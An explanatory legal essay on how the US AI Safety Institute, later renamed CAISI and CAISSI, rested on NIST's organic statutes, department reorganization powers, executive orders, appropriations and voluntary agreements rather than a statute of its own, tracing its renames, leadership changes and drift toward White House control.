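# The legal authorities behind the US AI Safety Institute, which had no statute of its own

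## The institute and the sources of an agency's legal power

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on measuring their risks. It opened in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it still exists in December 2026 under its third name. Congress never passed a law creating it. Its legal authority came from a department head's power to organize staff, the statutes that govern NIST, instructions from presidents, spending laws, and agreements that companies signed voluntarily.

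NIST is a laboratory and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. It had 3,400 employees and about as many guest researchers and students at the end of 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Its staff have set standards for weights and measures, created a standard for DNA profiling and examined steel from the wreckage of the World Trade Center. NIST is non-regulatory, which means it does research and publishes standards but does not license products or fine companies. A NIST standard usually binds a company only when another party adopts it, such as a regulator or a customer drafting a contract.

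NIST had worked on artificial intelligence long before 2023. It published a paper on information retrieval in 1993, worked on speech recognition in the same decade, and has studied bias in facial recognition for many years. That history matters legally because an office whose work resembles what NIST already did fits more easily under the statutes Congress wrote for NIST.

NIST (2023) described its first plans for the institute in a release published the day after the institute was announced at an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom. NIST planned to form a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations to develop ways of testing AI systems. It would also write guidance on generative AI and on marking AI-generated content, build test environments, and share methods with allied countries. By the end of 2024 the institute was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the safety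 of their models.

The office still does much of this work. It was renamed from an "institute" to a "center" in June 2025, and its published duties now lean further toward national security. The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The center also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. The office is small for this range of duties. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story carried by ABC News.

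The main dates are these:

- **30 October 2023.** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes a set of AI assignments for NIST.
- **1 November 2023.** The Biden administration announces the institute.
- **20 January 2025.** President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
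- **Autumn 2026.** The office becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared.
- **5 December 2026.** The center is still at work, with a draft document open for public comment until 22 February 2027, and still has no authorizing statute.

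House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, including one that would codify the center, giving an office created by the executive branch a basis in statute. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency can act only under a power granted by Congress or one that the Constitution gives the president. The Supreme Court stated the rule for agencies in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), writing that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it.

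For most civilian agencies, the main source of legal power is the organic statute, the law that establishes the agency and lists its functions. NIST's begins at section 271 of title 15 of the US Code, and other laws add to it. The Future of Life Institute's profile of the agency, *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, lists authority to collect and publish reference data, to conduct cybersecurity research and to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with outside parties. All of these powers predate the AI Safety Institute, so its lawyers had to fit its work within them.

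A president can tell an agency how to use the power it has. Executive Order 14110 did this by giving NIST several taskings, which are instructions to do a stated piece of work, usually by a deadline. But a president cannot enlarge an agency's power by signing an order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court found no act of Congress or clause of the Constitution that allowed the seizure. Because Truman lacked the power himself, his order could not give it to Sawyer. Some statutes grant a power specifically to the president, who may then pass it to an agency by order, but that power still comes from Congress.

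Because an executive order cannot add to an agency's statutory power, revoking the order cannot reduce that power. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, NIST lost its instructions to write certain documents, but the statutes that determined whether it could still choose to write them had not changed. Nor did the revocation automatically undo what agencies had already done. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling his advisers to review all policies, directives, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces notes to the US Code. Such a review would have had little point if those actions had lapsed automatically.

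Suppose a statute says that the research service of the Department of Agriculture "may conduct research on crop damage" and "shall publish a frost map each year." The secretary of agriculture sets up an Office of Orchard Frost within the service, moves ten scientists into it and appoints a director. The office can run experiments, publish advice and sign agreements with growers willing to host its sensors. The president then orders it to produce a guide for cherry growers within 180 days. The order is lawful because a guide based on the research is well within the statute. But neither the secretary nor the president can have the office fine a grower who refuses the sensors. A later secretary can close the office with a memorandum, and the cherry guide may disappear with it, but the department must still publish the frost map because the statute requires it.

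### Authorization and appropriation

An agency that has the legal power to do something still needs Congress to fund it. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it by law. Congress customarily handles programs and their funding in separate statutes. An authorization creates or approves a program or office and may cap its funding, while an appropriation lets an agency spend money for stated purposes.

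Congress can fund an office without a law establishing it. It appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, when no such law existed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill to codify the center, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in summer 2026, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

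Even if the larger figure had become law, it would not by itself have given the center any money. An authorization only allows for a later appropriation, which may be smaller or may never come. The $10 million was an appropriation, and by naming the center in a spending law, Congress at least showed that it knew of the office and was willing to fund it. Such a line does not give an office permanent standing or a list of duties. Congress writes new appropriations each year, and it could end its support by leaving the center out of the next act, without voting on whether to abolish it.

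### Duties, choices and consent

In a statute, "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" gives a choice. The June version of the codification bill uses both (House Science Committee, 2026). It says the secretary of commerce "may" study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency, so the secretary could legally choose not to do the study. A secretary who does carry out the study "shall" then take a further step, by a deadline, so that Congress can review it.

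The same distinction applies to NIST's existing AI work. NIST's public list, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, separates the work Congress assigned to the agency from the work presidents assigned. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems, an assignment no president could have cancelled by order. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, in January 2023, ten months before the institute existed. Biden asked for the companion document on generative AI in Executive Order 14110, and that instruction lapsed when Trump revoked the order. NIST had broad enough powers to write both documents, but Congress had required only the framework.

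A "shall" can also be weaker than it sounds. Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, such as issuing a report. They cannot easily enforce a duty as loose as supporting the development of technical standards, which is also one of NIST's mandates. Unenthusiastic officials can meet such a duty with very little work, and officials may be unable to do more if Congress appropriates very little money.

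Voluntary and compulsory programs differ in what the government can require of others. The Associated Press drew a comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national safety standards. AI developers agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the institute, but the government could not have compelled them to do so through NIST. The Trump administration kept the voluntary approach. Lutnick, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described an office that could tell people whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it." The office also had no general power over AI to draw on, because as of June 2025 Congress had enacted no law establishing broad authority to regulate the technology, according to the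 Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A voluntary program is much easier to start legally. To compel a company to hand over a model, an agency needs a statute that authorizes it to do so, usually with penalties and procedures. To test a model that a company offers, it needs only the power to do research, spend money and sign agreements, all of which NIST had. This largely explains how the institute could open without waiting for Congress. But it also meant that either the institute or the company could stop the testing, and it left the center with only a minor role in decisions where the government did use force of law. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, the center's parent, formally made the decision, but the center was involved only peripherally, according to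 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What could outlast a president

The institute survived Trump's repeal of Biden's order, even though Congress passed no law establishing it. In December 2024 there was reason to think it might not, because much of NIST's new direction came from that order, as Bloomberg Government noted, and Trump had promised to repeal it. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other organizations were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. In a June 2025 slide, NIST (2025) announced the center's new name and said it would stay within NIST.

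So the order cannot have been the institute's only support. But an office's survival is weak evidence about any one of its activities. Guidance, model testing, the consortium and the work with foreign counterparts each rested on a different mixture of statute, tasking, money and consent, and a new administration could drop one while keeping the rest. Each activity therefore has to be examined separately to see whether it depended on a particular president's support or rested on law that remains in force when presidents change.

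An activity is legally fragile if the executive branch can remove its legal basis without Congress. Activities that are not legally fragile can still stop, because officials can abandon work they are legally allowed to continue. In August 2026, for example, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, although no law had taken away NIST's power to publish them.

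## How the office was created, renamed and placed under new control

Many accounts trace the institute to Executive Order 14110. In an October 2024 National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, Paul Winfree, who had worked on budget policy in Trump's first White House, wrote that the order "established" it. *AI Pulse Check* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, linked the two more loosely, describing the institute as created "in furtherance of" the order, and mentioned fears that a repeal could lead to its dismantling. The difference matters because Trump's revocation of the order would have removed the institute's founding act if the order had created it.

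*Executive Order 14110* (2023), available in the Federal Register and on GovInfo, does not mention the institute. Biden gave the relevant assignments to the secretary of commerce, "acting through" NIST's director. The closest he came to requesting an institute was an instruction to launch "an initiative" on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, which NIST's existing laboratories could have run.

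Elsewhere in the same order, Biden established a White House AI Council. He also told the secretary of homeland security to establish an AI safety and security board, the health secretary to establish a task force, and the energy secretary to establish an office to coordinate AI development across the Energy Department's programs and its 17 national laboratories. If he had meant the order to create an institute at NIST, he would presumably have been just as explicit.

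The Department of Commerce (2023) first announced the institute publicly in a press release on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. It said it "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the work Biden had assigned to the department. The headline said the department was acting at Biden's direction, but the department cited no statute or internal order. It is also unclear what day the institute began to exist. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. NIST's bulletin on the appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, used both "will be established" and "was established" in the same paragraph.

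The executive order prompted the institute's creation but did not itself establish it. Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher, described the institute as "borne out of the executive order broadly but not specifically itemized in it," in a comment reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to repeal Biden’s AI executive order*. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, a January 2025 explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reached the same conclusion and attributed the institute's creation to the Commerce Department's longstanding legal authorities.

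### The secretary's power to organize the department

A cabinet secretary does not need a new law for each new office. Section 301 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the head of a department make regulations for its internal government and for "the distribution and performance of its business." In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court called this a housekeeping statute. A secretary can use it to decide who does what inside the department, but not to impose obligations on the public.

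Commerce also has a more specific source of power, the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950* (1950). Truman sent the plan to Congress under a 1949 law that let presidents rearrange departments unless either chamber objected. The Senate rejected his Plan No. 4 that May, but Plan No. 5 took effect a few days later. In 1984 Congress confirmed all such plans as law, so a later president cannot revoke Plan No. 5 the way he could revoke an executive order.

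The plan transferred to the secretary almost every function then held by the department's other officers, agencies and employees. It also lets the secretary assign any of the secretary's functions to any officer, agency or employee of the department. To carry out the plan, the secretary may move staff, property and unspent funds within Commerce.

Secretaries record these assignments in department organization orders. Order 30-2A, the Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016), delegates to NIST's director the functions that NIST's organic statute gives the secretary, and cites the 1950 plan as part of the authority for doing so. The director may delegate those functions to any NIST employee. A scientist who tests an AI model at the center therefore gets the authority to do so from Congress, through the secretary and the director, without needing a statute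 that mentions the center.

A companion order, 30-2B, lists the units inside NIST. NIST's director signed the 2020 version, the Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), which set up an Office of Advanced Manufacturing and abolished the Center for Nanoscale Science and Technology as a separate unit. Another NIST laboratory took over the center's functions and was to keep running it under its old name as a facility for outside researchers. The department abolished two computing laboratories in an earlier version, *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (1997), and used their resources to form the Information Technology Laboratory, which now develops NIST's cybersecurity standards.

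The 2020 order predates the institute and does not list it. If officials signed a separate order for the institute, the department's announcement did not mention it. This makes the founding harder to document but probably matters little legally, because the power to distribute work among employees does not depend on the list in the 2020 order.

A secretary who can form an office this way can also merge it, rename it or close it, because each step uses the same power. Just after the 2024 election, the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that a simple department-level action could change the institute's scope or eliminate it. The secretary's power has limits, though none of them guaranteed the institute's survival. Congress created NIST by statute, so the secretary cannot abolish it or cancel its statutory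 duties, and spending laws can require notice to congressional committees before some reorganizations.

### Was the institute unlawful?

Winfree, who by 2024 ran a think tank called the Economic Policy Innovation Center, thought the institute should not have existed. Writing a week after AI companies asked Congress to put it into law, he argued that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it, so it was operating without legislative authority or the accountability its ambitions required. He also objected to codifying it because he thought the largest companies would in effect choose their own regulator. His complaints about the money raise separate legal questions.

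He was right that no statute had created the institute, but offices inside agencies have never all needed statutes of their own. If they did, the Information Technology Laboratory would have been unlawful when Commerce formed it in 1997. An agency needs authority from Congress for the work it does. If NIST may study AI systems and publish what it learns, its director can assign that work to an existing laboratory or to a new group called an institute.

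The director cannot give the new group more power than NIST has. Winfree called the institute a regulator, and he would have had a very strong case if it had licensed AI models or fined their developers, because NIST had no such powers to pass on. The institute did neither. Whether its work was lawful depends on NIST's statutes and on how the department paid for it, not on the office being called an institute.

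A critic could have made a better argument from the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires Congress to establish by law the offices that federal officers hold. In July 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a criminal case against Trump because she found that no statute authorized the special counsel's appointment. But the clause applies only to people who exercise significant authority under federal law, such as a special counsel's power to prosecute. The institute's director was probably not an officer in this sense, because the director's powers were to oversee research, publish advice and test models with their developers' consent.

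Either argument would also have been hard to bring before a court. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Taxpayers who object to government spending rarely meet that test, and members of Congress usually fail it too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members failed it when they challenged a law that they said reduced their power. An AI developer that disliked the institute could decline to work with it, so it too would have struggled to show an injury.

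The most likely plaintiff was a company whose model had received a damaging public evaluation, but it would have faced an unfavorable precedent. Tobacco companies had sued the Environmental Protection Agency over a report that classified secondhand smoke as a carcinogen. In 2002 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, refused to review the report because it had no direct legal consequences for the companies, even though it could influence other people's decisions. An evaluation of an AI model appears similar in both respects.

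Winfree did not mention any lawsuit against the institute, and no reported court decision appears to have ruled on whether it could lawfully exist. Its supporters could not have used Executive Order 14110 to force Commerce to keep it open, even before Trump revoked the order, because under a standard clause the order created no rights enforceable in court.

### What happened to an office without a statute

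After the repeal, the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco and no clear future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the staff to continue their work unless Trump directed Commerce otherwise, and predicted that the office would at least be renamed. A month later, amid reports of job cuts at NIST, Meyer wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for." The institute survived and was renamed in June 2025.

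Transformer argued in July 2026 that codifying the center would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Codification would clearly make the center harder to abolish, since a secretary cannot close an office that Congress has required the department to maintain. Whether it would also insulate the center from political influence depends heavily on what the statute says, as the changes since June 2025 show.

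When Lutnick renamed the institute, the department said that the institute would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Biden had already given the institute a very similar role in a national security memorandum in October 2024, the Center for AI Policy noted. But officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift toward innovation and standard-setting, MeriTalk reported.

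If Congress had put the name "AI Safety Institute" in a statute, Lutnick could not have legally changed it, though he could perhaps have used another name in public. In September 2025 Trump authorized the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War, but its legal name stayed the same because only Congress could change it. Statutory duties would have constrained Lutnick more than a statutory name. For example, he could not have dropped a required program of safety research, though he could have assigned staff to spend most of their time on other work.

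In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that the removal was attributed partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent leader since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

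A statute that only created the post of director would not have protected Burns from being fired, because the official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress could have allowed removal only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court has struck down several restrictions of this kind since 2010. Requiring Senate confirmation would have given senators a say in choosing a replacement, but no power to block the firing.

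A statute could have done more to keep the center's work public. In May 2026 the department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. Transformer reported that the testing continued, citing two people familiar with the center's work.

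If Congress had required the center to publish a report within 90 days on every model it tested, withholding a report past the deadline would have broken the law. The members of Congress who began asking questions in August could have cited the missed deadline, and a court could have enforced it if someone with standing had sued. But a statute that required the center only to evaluate models would have let officials run every test and publish nothing. Even a strict publication rule would need exceptions for classified information and trade secrets, and an administration that wanted to withhold a report could try to stretch those exceptions.

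The center got its third and current name because of a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." He announced the order in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST updated its general AI page the following afternoon, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The center took its new name within two weeks of the order.

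The State Department's response to the new term suggests how a statutory name might have fared. An internal cable extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). A name enacted by Congress would be legal language, so if Commerce had followed the same approach, the center would probably have kept its old name in formal documents, even if its website used the new one.

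The center's move toward the White House may be the most consequential change. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

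In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement at different stages, and neither makes clear how much control the White House now has over the center's daily work. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings the tech industry disliked. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

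The center has never been legally independent, although the Associated Press called it an "independent division" of Commerce. It is part of NIST, whose director reports to the secretary, who answers to the president. But the 1950 plan limits how far Lutnick can formally share control. It lets him assign his functions to officers, agencies and employees of the Department of Commerce, and Kratsios and Cairncross work elsewhere. They can advise him and press for particular decisions, but the plan does not let him make them legally responsible for NIST's functions.

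A statute could have made the formal reporting lines clearer by placing the center in NIST and requiring its director to report to NIST's director. It would have done much less to limit informal pressure. A president can legitimately ask for a briefing on a dangerous model, and officials who want to keep their jobs may listen to the White House even if they formally report to someone else. Congress could have reduced the risk of altered findings by requiring the center to send its technical reports to congressional committees and the White House at the same time.

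## What NIST's own statutes allow

On 2 November 2023, a day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, NIST invited companies, universities and other organizations to join the institute's research consortium. NIST's Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), ends with a line citing the laws NIST relied on, all in title 15 of the US Code: section 3710a, which lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements; section 278h-1, which covers NIST's work on AI; and "272b and 272c." The line does not cite Executive Order 14110.

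In the body of the notice, NIST described the project as serving the order's priorities and assigned tasks, and it hoped to use the members' resources to meet the order's requirements. The order therefore explains much of why NIST started a consortium that week, but NIST relied on statutes for the authority to do so.

The notice's authority line mistakenly cites sections 272b and 272c. Section 272b requires NIST to send Congress a three-year budget estimate every year, according to the text on GovInfo, and there is no section 272c. NIST almost certainly meant subsections (b) and (c) of section 272, which list the agency's general functions and activities. A court would be unlikely to give this error much weight, because a misprint in a notice does not change what Congress authorized.

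NIST relied on the same statutes under Trump. In January 2026 the center asked the public how to secure AI agents, systems that can act on their own. The authority paragraph in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites sections 278h-1(b) and 272(b) and (c), and again no executive order. In May, when NIST (2026) renamed the consortium and changed its research goals, it cited the 2020 law that created section 278h-1, along with one of Trump's orders and his administration's AI Action Plan. Officials under two presidents with quite different AI policies thought the same statutes supported the work, although agencies write their own statements of authority and no court appears to have reviewed any of these.

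### The general functions in section 272

Congress formed NIST's predecessor in 1901 out of the Office of Standard Weights and Measures. In 1988, the agency got its current name and a broader mission of helping American industry compete.

Section 272(b) of title 15 of the U.S. Code authorizes the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to carry out the purposes of NIST's governing statute. Under section 271, those purposes include providing the measurements and quality assurance techniques that underpin commerce, product reliability and public safety. Congress introduced its list of 13 functions in section 272(b) with the word "including," so NIST can also do unlisted things that serve the same purposes. Section 272(c) adds 32 activities that the secretary "may, among other things" carry out through the director.

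Several of the clauses on measurement and testing easily cover artificial intelligence, though neither list mentions it. NIST may develop methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems," including those the federal government uses (paragraph (b)(8)). It may also help industry develop measurement methods (paragraph (b)(6)), research test methods for computers and ways to protect the information on them (paragraph (c)(14)), and do whatever computer science research its other functions require (paragraph (c)(23)). An AI model running on a computer is a system in the ordinary sense of the word, and a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, is a way of measuring it.

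Other clauses cover work with companies. NIST may help industry improve quality and ensure that products are reliable (b)(1), and it may accept visiting researchers, money and equipment from companies (c)(7). It may also sign contracts, cooperative research arrangements and "other transactions," which are agreements exempt from many of the usual rules for federal contracts and grants (b)(4). Congress added the authority for other transactions in 2022. These clauses roughly describe the help a developer wants when it asks outside experts to test its model, and paragraph (b)(4) lets NIST put the terms in writing.

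Under (b)(10), NIST may also work with other agencies, companies, states and foreign governments on standard practices and voluntary consensus standards. A voluntary consensus standard is one that companies, researchers and other participants agree on, usually in a private standards organization. This clause covers most of the institute's work writing guidance and comparing testing methods with its foreign counterparts.

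Finally, NIST may advise government and industry on "scientific and technical problems" (b)(11). Under section 273, it can work for the federal government, states, friendly countries, and firms and individuals in the United States or friendly countries, among others. NIST could therefore study a model's behavior for the Defense Department or for the model's developer. When it works for a foreign government or company, it must coordinate with other agencies, in particular the State Department.

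The same statutes give NIST a good deal of freedom over what it publishes. Under (c)(27), it "may" publish technical data that are important to industry or the general public and unavailable elsewhere. The administration therefore did not breach this clause when, in June 2026, it stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. But section 278i requires NIST's director to keep the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee "fully and currently informed" about all of NIST's activities. That duty covers the center's testing, even if the results are not published. The section sets no deadline or format, and a committee that felt poorly informed would probably have to rely on hearings and pressure over funding.

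### The AI duties and powers in section 278h-1

Congress wrote section 278h-1 as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it attached to the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The act's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code describes AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. Large language models, which predict text, fit this definition, although the act became law almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

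NIST's main duties are in subsection (a) of section 278h-1, as printed in the U.S. Code. "The Institute," meaning NIST as a whole, "shall" advance standards, guidelines and related methods for AI. It must also support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems, technical standards that promote trustworthy AI, and standards for testing AI systems and their training data for bias.

Later subsections add more specific duties:

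- **Risk management framework.** The director had to work with other organizations to develop a voluntary framework within two years of 1 January 2021, and must update it periodically.
- **Standards bodies.** NIST must take part in developing AI standards and specifications, with the aim of making them trustworthy, technically current and open to everyone with a stake in them.
- **Data sharing.** Within one year, the director had to write guidance on voluntary arrangements for sharing data among companies, federally funded research centers and agencies.
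- **Datasets.** Within the same year, the director had to develop best practices for documenting the data used to train AI, such as where the data came from, why someone collected them and which populations they leave out.

Congress required the framework to include case studies and common definitions of safety, robustness, privacy, fairness, bias and other properties, and barred it from requiring anyone to use a particular product. An administration that dislikes how the framework treats bias could therefore rewrite that part, but could not lawfully leave bias undefined. Congress set no timetable for updates, so officials could also leave an old version in place for years.

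NIST's optional powers are mostly in subsection (b), where the director "may" support measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. The listed subjects include safety and robustness, resistance to adversarial attacks, auditing mechanisms, and benchmarks for accuracy and safety. The director may add any other area he or she considers critical to developing and deploying trustworthy AI. The director may also produce datasets for AI research and sign contracts and research agreements, a power that largely repeats the one in section 272.

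Under subsection (g), which Congress added in 2022, the director "may" establish testbeds, including virtual ones. Experiments in these controlled environments can examine weaknesses and conditions that might cause an AI system to fail or leave it open to attack. NIST's public list of its mandates describes the 2022 law as directing the agency to establish testbeds, but the statute only permits it to do so.

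Congress required NIST to write guidance and take part in standards work, but left benchmarks, testbeds and agreements with developers to the director's choice. A director could therefore meet every duty in section 278h-1 without testing any company's model. A director who wants to test models has the same statutory options whether or not a president has asked for the tests.

By the time the institute opened, Congress had already told NIST to produce AI standards and permitted it to research AI safety, although section 278h-1 does not name the institute. The section's text is hard to reconcile with Winfree's claim in National Review that the institute operated "without any legislative authority."

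Paragraph (b)(3) lets NIST's director support "one or more institutes" to advance measurement science and guidelines for trustworthy AI, but it refers to the national AI research institutes, a separate program that funds partnerships outside the government. NIST helped set up one of these with several universities, the TRAILS Institute, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's profile of the agency. The AI Safety Institute was an office of federal employees inside NIST, which did not need paragraph (b)(3) to create it.

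### What the CHIPS and Science Act added

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 contains another AI provision for NIST, now codified at 42 U.S.C. § 18937. Under this provision, NIST's director "shall continue" to support the development of AI and carry out the activities of the 2020 act, including by expanding NIST's scientific staff and research infrastructure. The director must also support standards for safe and trustworthy AI. The rest of the section covers a framework for managing AI risks, and cybersecurity tools and best practices for AI.

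Fifteen months before Commerce announced the institute, Congress had told NIST to hire more AI scientists and build more facilities for them. This gave the institute some support, because NIST could follow the instruction either by enlarging an existing laboratory or by setting up a new office.

The provision is better read as requiring NIST to maintain a serious AI program while letting it choose which of the permitted projects to include. A supporter of the institute could argue that the optional activities in section 278h-1(b) became compulsory in 2022, because the director "shall" carry out the activities of the 2020 act. This reading is possible but weak. Congress added the testbed power in the same part of the CHIPS Act and wrote "may," which would be an odd choice if it was making NIST's optional AI work mandatory.

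### The authorized sums and their expiry

Section 278h-1 also authorized money for NIST's AI work over five fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Amount authorized |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $64.00 million |
| 2022 | $70.40 million |
| 2023 | $77.44 million |
| 2024 | $85.18 million |
| 2025 | $93.70 million |

The amounts grow by 10% a year and total about $391 million. They covered everything NIST did under the section. Congress set aside no share for the institute, which did not exist when Congress wrote the list. The amounts were only authorizations, so Congress still had to appropriate the money.

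The section lists no amount for any later year, so this authorization of funds expired when fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025. NIST's duties and powers did not expire with it, because Congress set no end date for the instructions on standards and the risk management framework, or for the powers over testbeds and agreements. If Congress had wanted NIST to stop this work in 2025, it could have included a sunset clause, which ends a program or power on a stated date.

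The lapse mainly affects how Congress handles spending bills. Under House rules, a member can object to an appropriation for a program without a current authorization, although the House often waives the rule. If Congress passes the appropriation, the agency can spend the money. Congress funds many programs this way for years after their authorizations expire. It funded the center in fiscal 2026, the first year after the sums authorized in section 278h-1 ended.

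Expiry does make it politically harder to argue for funding. While the list was current, supporters of NIST's AI work could cite a figure Congress had already approved and use it as a target for the next budget. Now they have to justify a figure without that precedent.

### How well the text fits the work

The table compares five kinds of work with the closest statutory text. "Plain" means the wording covers the work without much argument, and "stretched" means NIST has to rely on a general phrase or a broad reading.

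| Work | Closest text | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing guidance on AI risks | 278h-1(a) and (c); 272(b)(10) | Plain. Congress requires some of it. |
| Building evaluations | 272(b)(8); 278h-1(b)(1) and (g) | Plain. The clauses cover test methods, benchmarks and testbeds. |
| Testing a developer's model with its consent | 272(b)(1) and (b)(4); 278h-1(b)(1) and (b)(5) | Mostly plain for reliability and security, though the clauses are more about methods than individual products. |
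| Testing foreign models | 272(b)(11) and (c)(27); 278h-1(b)(1) | Plain for measuring a model that anyone can download. Stretched for judging a rival country's strategy. |
| Assessing national-security capabilities | 272(b)(11); 278h-1(b)(1) | Stretched. The clauses cover safety and security but do not mention weapons. |

Foreign models were part of the center's remit from the start. When Lutnick renamed it, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised its focus on the risks of both domestic and foreign models (quoted by MacKenzie). Section 272(c)(5) allows NIST to cooperate with foreign scientific institutions to understand technological developments in other countries, but downloading a Chinese model and testing it without the developer's help is not cooperation. The power to advise the government on technical problems is a better basis for such tests. If American agencies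 and companies are deciding whether to use DeepSeek's models, NIST can properly tell them how secure those models are.

The center's aims go somewhat further. In a March 2026 presentation to an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among the things the center tracks. Comparing Chinese and American models on the same tests is clearly measurement, but estimating how China's government might use its models is closer to intelligence analysis, which no clause in section 272 or 278h-1 describes. NIST's lawyers could point out that competitiveness is one of the agency's founding purposes, but Congress wrote that purpose mainly to help manufacturers.

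### Testing an unreleased model for weapons-related capabilities

Testing for weapons-related capabilities is the hardest case. Suppose a developer lets the center's staff use a finished but unreleased model for two weeks. They ask it to troubleshoot the growth of a dangerous virus, score the answers and estimate how much it would help someone with modest training. They send their findings to the developer and to other agencies. NIST's statutes let it set standards and conduct measurement research, but it is less obvious that they let it assess whether one company's product could help someone make weapons.

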